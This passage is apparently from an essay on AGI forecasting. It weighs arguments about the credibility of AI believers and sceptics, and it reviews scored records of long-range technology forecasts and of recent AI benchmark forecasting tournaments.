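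The artist and scholar Grba (2025) adds a commercial motive in *Insidious Imaginaries*. According to Grba, leading AI companies warn that AGI could be catastrophic, then argue that only prominent companies with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. These warnings make the companies look responsible and help them keep a privileged position. Grandiose promises also help to sell AI, and Grba thinks "magic" or "deity" could replace "superintelligence" in many of these stories without changing their meaning.

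These motives make a company's claim that AGI is near weak evidence, but they are not evidence against it. A company that fears regulation may instead prefer to describe its product as ordinary software. Grba also argues that AGI would be a unique event, so nobody can calibrate predictions of it against precedents. If that is right, nobody can calibrate predictions that it won't happen either, so Grba needs a different argument for calling speculation about AI "utterly frivolous".

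Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the intelligence of believers. Cegłowski observes that many believers are "freakishly smart" and suspects that very clever people are especially vulnerable to this idea. Richard Hanania, interviewing the economist Robin Hanson in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, counts their intelligence in the idea's favour, because clever people seldom join apocalyptic cults.

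### Two clowns

In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Matthew Gray says that a useful argument is more likely to work when its conclusion is true than when it is false. For example, one can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second claim implies that 0 = 1.

Mocking opponents for their imagination provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, because the traits being mocked are equally likely whether the opponents' forecast is right or wrong. Suppose that half the people who expect AGI within ten years grew up on science fiction and want to live forever. They would have had the same childhoods and the same wishes if AGI were ninety years away. Likewise, a professor who has never been able to picture anything new will be just as unimaginative whether AI stalls next year or cures cancer. Each accusation may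 well explain correctly why someone holds a belief, but people often hold true beliefs for bad reasons.

Cegłowski's own opening story shows the alternative. Before the first atomic test, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists addressed this apocalyptic fear by calculating whether the reaction could sustain itself.

The outside view deserves more credit than Gray's clowns suggest. Gray agrees that a crankish appearance is some evidence against a claim, but holds that it hardly matters once we have heard the arguments. This assumes that we can tell good arguments from bad ones. Cegłowski says he can't always do this. When he listened to late-night radio on the drive home, he used to become convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Suppose someone finds 90 percent of clever sound arguments convincing, and 80 percent of clever unsound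 ones. Being convinced by a clever argument should then multiply their odds that it is sound by only 90/80, or 1.125. They are right to stay close to their starting probability, but they should do the same after hearing a clever talk against superintelligence.

Gray also worries that the outside view leads people to dismiss everyone who is unusual and right. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, and anyone who relied on that pattern to bet against the Wright brothers would have lost, though they would have won every earlier bet. Whether this was a good policy depends on the odds and on how bad it is to miss the exception.

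### Mechanisms and limits

"You haven't thought of this" can be a good objection when "this" is specific. Cegłowski argued that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that a program on a server would be similarly helpless. Gray replied that the program could hire someone online to do it, a mechanism Cegłowski had overlooked. Anyone can check whether people accept jobs from strangers online.

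Doubters can name mechanisms too. Cegłowski argued that minds need years of experience, so a young AI would have to learn at a human pace. Gray replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's data would have about 50,000 years of medical experience. One could object that records omit much of what a doctor sees and hears, but this would be a dispute about data, which people can investigate.

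*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes how developers market AI for "conceptually impossible tasks", in which the data have no causal connection with what the system is supposed to predict. The doubter here claims that no amount of intelligence will extract information that the data do not contain. A believer can then try to show that the causal connection exists.

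Brooks has met his own demand for stated limits, with mixed results. In his essay on humanoid robots, he says that language models cannot reason and can only predict likely next words. That limit has already failed, since language models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. His limit on robot prices is more interesting. Computing became cheap because engineers halved the current needed to represent a 1 or a 0 about 22 times, a factor of roughly four million. A robot that lifts real objects cannot shrink like that. Brooks thinks today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, so he expects their price to fall by a factor of four at most. This estimate ignores savings from cheaper manufacturing, but it is specific enough to be proved wrong, which is what he wanted from his opponents. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* similarly gives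 a figure of ten to twenty years for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

A forecaster who predicts a machine that can do almost anything has to say what it could not do, and so does one who predicts that AI will stop somewhere. If someone says that machines will never "really" understand, but names nothing they would therefore be unable to do, no achievement can refute the claim. Saying that some limit must exist is not enough. Yudkowsky calls relying on such a limit the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy, and points out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either. Cegłowski grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart. A forecaster who predicts a plateau just above human ability therefore has to give a reason for placing it there.

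### When a forecaster's type is evidence

Both sides can cite past blunders, but *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that knowing about the failures of nerve and imagination Clarke described does not necessarily make anyone's forecasts accurate. An accusation about an opponent's character is evidence against their forecast only if people with that character have forecast worse on comparable questions. Tetlock provided evidence of this kind when he found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea.

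To show the same for the "unimaginative" or the "credulous", researchers would have to classify people without looking at their views on AI. Otherwise "unimaginative" will just mean "expects less than I do". Both groups would have to answer the same questions, giving probabilities and deadlines, with an agreed way to decide each outcome. The researchers would also have to count every forecast, including dull ones that are easily forgotten.

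The choice of questions can decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose a bold forecaster gives each of 40 AI milestones an 80 percent chance, and a cautious one gives each of them 20 percent. If 28 of them happen, the bold forecaster's average Brier score is 0.22 and the cautious one's is 0.46, where lower is better. If only 12 happen, the scores are reversed. Neither forecaster distinguished between the milestones, so the winner depends on whether the organisers chose easy or hard ones. A fair test would also check whether each group gave higher probabilities to the milestones that happened than to those that did not. Many of the milestones may also depend on a single development, such as larger models continuing to improve, in which case the 40 results would provide much less evidence than 40 independent ones.

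If there is good data and events that believers gave a 70 percent chance have happened 40 percent of the time, a reader can treat their next 70 percent as about 40, provided the new question is similar enough. A record of forecasting next year's test scores may be little help in correcting forecasts of a takeoff. A reader who has a relevant record doesn't need the accusation, because the correction is the same whether the believers were credulous, greedy or just used a bad method.

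### Why the sides talk past each other

In the interview with Hanania, Hanson describes what happens when a small group adopts a view that most people find unlikely. Its members work out a great deal of detail, invent terms and hold meetings. They resent that outsiders discuss only whether the basic idea is plausible. The group pays more attention to famous critics, who tend to be dismissive and to know few of the details, than to obscure critics who have read the material. Because the famous critics know so little, the group becomes more convinced that nobody has a real answer.

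Hanson's example is people who think the official account of the 9/11 attacks is false, which is not a neutral comparison. Small groups have also worked out detailed scientific theories that turned out to be true, so the pattern alone doesn't show who is right. But it does explain where both accusations come from. Insiders see people who haven't followed the details as unable to grasp the idea, while outsiders see the details as elaborate fantasy.

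Often outsiders are arguing about the prior odds in Bayes' rule, while insiders are arguing about the likelihood ratio. Suppose an outcome starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the insiders' evidence, properly weighed, multiplies its odds by 50. Its probability rises to just under 5 percent. The outsiders are right that the outcome is still unlikely, and the insiders are right that the outsiders have ignored evidence that made it almost fifty times as probable. Insiders may also overestimate their evidence, because detail makes a story more convincing than it should be.

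Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Pessimistic conclusions rested on more premises than optimistic ones, which fits Hanson's description, but the difference was small (5.85 against 5.47 on average). Speakers left about a third of the causal claims implicit, so some of the mechanisms that Brooks asks for may exist but have gone unstated. On existential risk, the two sides seldom disagreed about present facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

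Gray suggests looking for "cruxes", claims where a change of mind would also change someone's view of the larger question. One of his own is that computing ability helps a system improve itself, in a feedback loop with a doubling time closer to weeks than to years. He tells Cegłowski that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped believing this.

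## The record of long-range technology forecasts

Old predictions should show whether imaginative people forecast technology better or worse than cautious ones. Several researchers have collected forecasts made decades ago and marked them right or wrong. The hit rates they report range from 3 to 76 percent, and much of the difference comes from which predictions they chose and how strictly they marked them.

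### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Sceptics often reply that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. Karnofsky responds in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, for which he had the research firm Arb score forecasts from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Because they became famous by entertaining readers, he took them as a sample of thoughtful people who were not especially lucky forecasters. Some selection for accuracy may remain, since a writer whose imagined futures had come to look silly might have dropped out of the Big Three.

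Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions using pattern-matching software. It dropped predictions unrelated to technology and marked the rest "unambiguously right", "ambiguous or near miss" or "unambiguously wrong". Scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). Most predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally gave these the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

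| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Of the predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, again leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. The strictest category, difficult and dated predictions purely about what technology could do, has only 18 clear results for the three writers combined. Asimov's 83 percent in that category is five right and one wrong.

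In 1949 Clarke wrote that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted, among other things, that nobody would invent time travel. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected much ground traffic to float a foot or two above the road.

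Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and concluded that the three together could be called "mediocre" but not "hopeless". Leech reached a similar verdict in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022): "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either." Karnofsky admits that there is no benchmark for what would count as fine, and asks readers to judge the predictions for themselves.

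He then argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than these because they draw on surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and practice in calibration. He thinks people should take them seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's or Heinlein's guesses. That is easier to accept for Asimov's guesses than for Heinlein's, because a forecast that AI will transform the world within decades counts as a difficult prediction, and Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

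### Disputed scores

Arb offered readers $5 for each entry they persuaded it to change, and it changed some. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net with an "electronic brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control by a computer, and thought the prediction was plainly wrong. Arb agreed to move it to "ambiguous". Heinlein also wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. Arb took this to mean cheap trips for ordinary customers, which would make it wrong. The same reader took it to mean that the technology would be available to anyone willing to fund it, which would arguably make it right.

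Karnofsky disagreed with one of Arb's difficulty ratings. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb lowered the prediction's difficulty from 4 to 3, but Karnofsky thought it more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions that kept a 4.

Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. Ten matched predictions that Arb had found, and seven of those got the same score. The model generally scored more harshly than Arb, and Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring the scores closer, so two independent scorers might agree less often.

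People can also reach opposite verdicts on the same list of predictions. Justin Rye reviewed Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 and found them laughably inaccurate. SciFiWright's *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions* follows Rye's format and calls the predictions, on the whole, "both bold and accurate".

### Well-known futurists

The engineer Dan Luu also wanted to avoid choosing forecasters for their accuracy, so he took them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He reviewed eight and left out six others, including Stephen Hawking, whose predictions are mostly about a future too distant to check. Only three of the eight had made enough clear predictions for Luu to calculate a meaningful accuracy rate. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that technology will accelerate towards a "singularity", was right about 4 of 59 predictions, or 7 percent. The business speaker Patrick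 Dixon was right about 8 of 79, or 10 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku was right about 3 percent of the predictions in the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*. The predictions of Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were mostly too vague to score.

Luu also listed, from memory, some people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, made nine scorable predictions about computing in 2004 and got 4.5 right, counting partial credit. In their internal memos of the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives gave no clear dates, but they foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system.

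According to Luu, the accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and criticised their own past mistakes. The inaccurate ones knew their subjects only superficially and applied one or two big ideas to everything, often the idea that exponential growth would continue. This resembles Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, though Luu says he read Tetlock's account only after writing nearly all of the review. Luu admits that his comparison may be biased, because he chose the successful group from forecasters he remembered as successful. Many well-informed people also forecast badly. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as head of Microsoft, had equally good information but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

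In Luu's quick look, pessimistic forecasters did no better than optimistic ones. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Ehrlich's predictions were as bold as Kurzweil's, so their failure is not evidence against cautious forecasting.

The only really cautious forecaster in the review is the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his resolved bets. He mostly waits for someone to say something extreme and then bets against it. He had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Luu points out that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan also chooses which bets to accept, so his record shows that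 he is good at spotting exaggeration, not that predicting little change is always right.

Forecasters who try to avoid past errors can make the opposite error. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier futurists had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop, and he tried to avoid their mistake. In 1981 he predicted that many space colonies would exist by about 2010, with new ones under construction every year. The earlier futurists' failure of imagination was real, but it was weak evidence of how far spaceflight would go next.

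### Why the two verdicts differ

Karnofsky and Luu discuss mostly different people, so they could both be right. Kurzweil is the only forecaster they both assess, and his case shows how much the results depend on the scoring. His supporters often repeat a count in which 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86 percent. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one of these supporters had cited and arrived at a success rate of 7 percent.

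Karnofsky relied on two assessments posted on the forum LessWrong. In the first, volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, and roughly as many came out true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In the second, about 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky described the record as between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that the second assessment got its figure of 12 percent "true" by pooling every rating, even though volunteers had skipped questions as they liked. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". The complaint about pooling is reasonable, but averaging pulls disputed predictions towards the middle, and only 32 of the 105 rounded to "false" by the same method.

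Luu marks predictions exactly as written. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use, and Luu marked this wrong because of the "and". Neural networks, surely the more important half, were in wide use by then. Luu is logically correct, since a conjunction is false if either part is, but strict scoring makes the hit rate depend heavily on how many details forecasters put into each sentence. If each prediction has three independent details, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, a scorer who marks details separately will report about 60 percent, and one who requires all three will report about 22 percent.

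Luu also thinks Arb was too generous about what counts as a prediction. One passage that it marked "unambiguously right" is mostly questions, such as whether the public would lose interest in sports if computers made the results more predictable. Others are claims that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend would continue. Luu would have excluded such passages and counted near misses as misses. He still agrees that the three novelists would have scored well above his futurists. The last column of the table of Arb's results supports this, since counting every doubtful case as a miss lowers the scores only to between 28 and 40 percent.

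The rest of the disagreement arises because Karnofsky and Luu use the record to answer different questions. Karnofsky asks whether forecasting decades ahead is hopeless, and a set of non-obvious predictions that is 40 percent right suggests it isn't. Luu asks whose vision of the future people can rely on. If Kurzweil's vision had come true, people in 2019 would have had computers made of nanotubes and spent time in virtual worlds they could feel as well as see. A reader who planned for that world would have planned badly, even if a few of the predictions came close.

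Luu does not accept that newer methods have solved the problem either. One report that Karnofsky cites uses a model whose probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34 to 88 percent, depending mainly on how much computing prices fall after 2025. Luu says that someone without deep expertise in computer chips guessed the size of that fall, and that it would have been more honest about the uncertainty to guess about AI directly. The model does at least show which guess matters most, so someone who knows more about chips can replace that guess.

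### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Academic studies avoid some of these problems by starting from a fixed list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale ("Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops", "What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

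*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent of the forecasts passed. Experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, direct satellite broadcasts and lasers. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the 100 forecasts on their main list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, calling them even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, and infers that they gave each of the main 100 a probability above 83 percent. On that reading, they were badly overconfident. Karnofsky distinguishes overconfidence from a lack of foresight. He thinks past forecasters often got 40 to 50 percent of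 interesting predictions right while sounding far too certain.

The forecasters were overconfident, but a consistent sceptic would also have done worse than someone who gave every innovation even odds. Someone who gave each of the 100 innovations a 90 percent chance would have had a Brier score of 0.45, where lower is better. A sceptic who gave each a 10 percent chance would have scored 0.37, and someone who gave each a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25.

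### Field, method and horizon

In Albright's study, about 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, attributes the difference to the pace of change. Someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Albright suggests that in 1967 the costs and capabilities of computers were already following steady trends that forecasters could extend.

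If Albright is right that computing forecasts have a better record because of the steady trend behind them, forecasts about AI should share that record only on questions that have such a trend. The consequences of a trend are harder to predict than the trend itself. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that households would install many of them. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on a 1968 volume of predictions for 2018. She found that inventors had produced most of the machines people expected, but that most of those machines had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated".

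In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate overall. Forecasts from experts included the largest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. A forecaster could therefore ask experts whether AI will acquire some ability and use trends to estimate when.

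Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts they studied succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and 14 percent at longer horizons, according to a summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti's own result looks very different. They took 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, giving partial credit for partly correct ones, and the average score was 0.76.

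| Study | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | Panel's average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 | Event came within 30% of the forecast horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Event came within 30% of the forecast horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

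Different definitions of success explain part of the gap between 14 and 76 percent. If someone in 1995 predicted a device for 2020 and engineers had it working in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, because the device existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the device arrived 15 years early and they would allow an error of only 30 percent of the 25-year horizon, or seven and a half years. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and they required only that a system had been tested, not that armies had adopted it.

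Kott and Perconti, like Albright, found that forecasts about information did better. Forecasts about sensing, networks, command and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

### Feasible, but not so soon

The essay *Futurism's Track Record* holds that informed opinion usually underestimates what will become technically feasible, while futurists predict this correctly but expect it too soon.

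The evidence on timing is mixed. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. Luu marked him wrong for predicting that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field, but within a few years anyone could have a program paint a picture from a written description. In Kott and Perconti's list, 66 of the 81 forecasts were at least half right by 2020, and 72 pointed to technologies that researchers were still developing successfully. So at least six of the failed forecasts may have been early.

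Fye and colleagues, however, found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Futurists sometimes overestimate it too. Dixon wrote in 1998 that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, and they did so long before that. One possible explanation for the difference is that Fye and colleagues studied forecasts from many kinds of source, while *Futurism's Track Record* covers people known for predicting dramatic change. Another is that nobody can tell how early a forecast was until the event happens, so forecasts of things that still don't exist may drop out of such comparisons. Either way, the data do not support routinely adding ten years to every technology forecast.

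The claim about informed opinion is harder to test, because none of these studies recorded what informed people believed at the time. Arb's difficulty ratings come closest, since they estimate how far each prediction departed from conventional wisdom. Of the 62 difficult predictions with clear results, 25 came true. If informed people had expected none of them to come true, they would have been wrong about 25 and right about 37, which is a better record than the novelists'. Hindsight may also have influenced the ratings, because a scorer who knows that a prediction came true will more readily call it "prescient".

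### What the hit rates leave out

A sceptic who rejected every forecast in these studies would have been right about 56 percent of the time against the science-fiction writers, 55 percent against Kahn and Wiener, and over 90 percent against Kurzweil, but only about a quarter of the time against the military forecasts. This is an unfair way to compare boldness with caution, because the forecasters had to choose what to predict and the sceptic only had to reject their choices. Someone can also always improve a sceptic's record by including more far-fetched predictions.

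Few sceptics publish lists of technologies that they think will not arrive, since someone who expects little to change has little reason to write about the future. Kott and Perconti's set includes a few negative forecasts, all from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He predicted, for example, that laser weapons would not be available on vehicles or aircraft, while two of the other sources predicted a laser that could destroy aircraft. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters, partly because they had reduced O'Hanlon's carefully qualified forecasts to flat statements. They also mention a 1981 exercise on mental health care that was unusually balanced, with nine developments that forecasters expected and nine that they did not. Thirteen of the 18 judgments were right after 30 years, but that total does not show whether the positive or the negative ones did better.

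Many of the bold forecasters' correct predictions were cautious ones. Kurzweil was right that there would be no global economic collapse, and that cochlear implants, which were already spreading, would be common. Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's correct predictions were, in effect, that progress would not be very exciting. A hit rate counts these the same as Asimov's prediction of a reading screen, so forecasters can score better by mixing safe predictions with wild ones.

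The predictions that people remember are an even worse guide. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right has 20 successes to advertise. Andy Hinesight, a blog by a professional futurist, reports that he and his colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67 percent correct, and that he was surprised when he reread Albright, whose outside panel had judged fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts correct. Doubters have the opposite problem, because people remember their mistakes, as in Clarke's list of experts' blunders.

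A more serious gap, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that their study did not count technologies that appeared without any of their sources having forecast them. O'Neill made such a miss in 1983, when he listed family aircraft and magnetic flight among the industries in which the United States had to compete but left out software. Hit rates measure how often imagined things happen. To decide how much weight a failure of imagination deserves, one also needs to know how often people had imagined the things that did happen, and none of these studies measured that.

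### What a fair comparison would need

A researcher with no stake in the dispute could measure this by listing the important technologies of, say, 2020, then searching books and articles from 1990 to see who had expected each one, who had dismissed it and who had not mentioned it. The researcher would also need a list of technologies that people discussed in 1990 but that never arrived. Without that second list, people who predicted everything would look like good forecasters.

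The researcher would also have to work out what cautious people expected. They rarely wrote forecasts, but they acted on their expectations. A telephone company that ordered equipment to last 30 years, for example, was in effect predicting that nothing would replace it before then. Records of such decisions would need interpretation, but they cover the people whom lists of famous predictions leave out.

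Muehlhauser complained that nobody had polled experts in 1967 on Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations. With such a poll, scorers could give forecasters much more credit for being right where the experts were wrong than for repeating what everyone expected. A simple extension of measured trends would be a second baseline. Scorers should not know who made a prediction, since Heinlein's admirers and critics can read the same sentence in opposite ways. At least two scorers should mark each prediction, so that readers can see how often scorers disagree.

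Old predictions will never meet all of these conditions. Many lack a date or a measurable result. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 study for the US Defense Department in which one of Fye's coauthors warned against such forecasts. Forecasting tournaments avoid many of these problems by fixing the questions, dates and scoring rules before anyone knows the answers, but so far they have mostly covered the next few years rather than the next fifty.

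## The record of AI forecasts made in tournaments and surveys

Since 2021, researchers have asked forecasters for numerical predictions of what AI would do by set dates, many of which have now passed. Most of the forecasts of AI's abilities were too low, but some of the same forecasters were far too optimistic about other technologies. Simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as individual forecasters.

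### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions that run from high-school to professional level. One of the others tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video, and the last tests whether it can still classify pictures altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each benchmark. They predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

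| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

For MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the range that the forecasters were 90 percent sure of. Steinhardt also underestimated progress. In 2021 he found their forecast of 52 percent on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high, but a system came within two points of it three years early.

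The miss on MATH was partly due to timing. Google published the 50.3 percent score, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited a day, the forecasters' 12.7 percent would have been too high. They were still badly wrong about the pace of progress, because they had not expected anything like Minerva for years. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from a separate group with a good record, which gave only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50 percent by 2026.

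### What one forecaster found easy to imagine

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts of benchmark results for June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* records his reasoning and is a rare case of a forecaster writing down how much progress was "easy to imagine" before the result was known. Minerva answered each MATH problem many times and took the most common answer. Steinhardt thought a better way to choose among these answers could add up to 25 points, and found 8 easy to imagine. Better prompts for step-by-step reasoning might add 10, with 3 to 5 easy to imagine, and more training on mathematical text might add perhaps 5. Combining such improvements, he found a gain of 14 points easy to imagine and 21 fairly plausible, and thought 28 was not out of the question.

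He checked the easily imagined gain against other evidence rather than assuming it was likely. He first estimated that, if some large organisation tried, there was a 75 percent chance of gaining more than 14 points and an even chance of gaining more than 21. Continuing the trend on MATH literally gave a score of 85.1 percent. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60 percent of its earlier speed, which gave a score of 71 percent. He estimated a 12 percent chance of no significant progress, based on how often laboratories published relevant papers. He also considered adjusting upwards because his earlier forecasts had been too low. His final medians were 73 percent for MATH, after a small adjustment towards the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus, and 82 percent for MMLU.

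The results were 69.6 and 86.4 percent. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt found that most of the improvements he had listed for MATH had happened, plausibly at about the size he had imagined. He had forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as being bigger, and that a new system might be worse than Minerva in some respects. The list of improvements and the slowed-down trend had both pointed to 71 percent, so we can't tell from the result which deserves the credit. Two benchmarks in one year are also a small test.

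Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first that year and the Hypermind forecasters last. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5 percent, although he had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2. A year earlier he had thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the hired forecasters did, but in this round the experts did better. He attributed this partly to effort, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and had some money at stake.

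### The tournament of 2022

The experts in Steinhardt's second comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

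| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer, but they too had thought each of these outcomes less likely than not. They gave each one between two and four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these likelihood ratios could be multiplied, and together they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected. If that counts as one surprise, it favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

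### Hydrogen, carbon capture and straight lines

The superforecasters who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

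The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. If the superforecasters had missed the olympiad gold because they could not imagine technology changing quickly, they should also have underestimated progress on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

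Individual forecasters did not beat two rules that require no imagination. One predicts no change, and the other, *trend extrapolation*, continues a measured trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. When no nuclear attack occurs, a forecaster who gave one a 3 percent chance scores slightly worse than a rule that gave it no chance.

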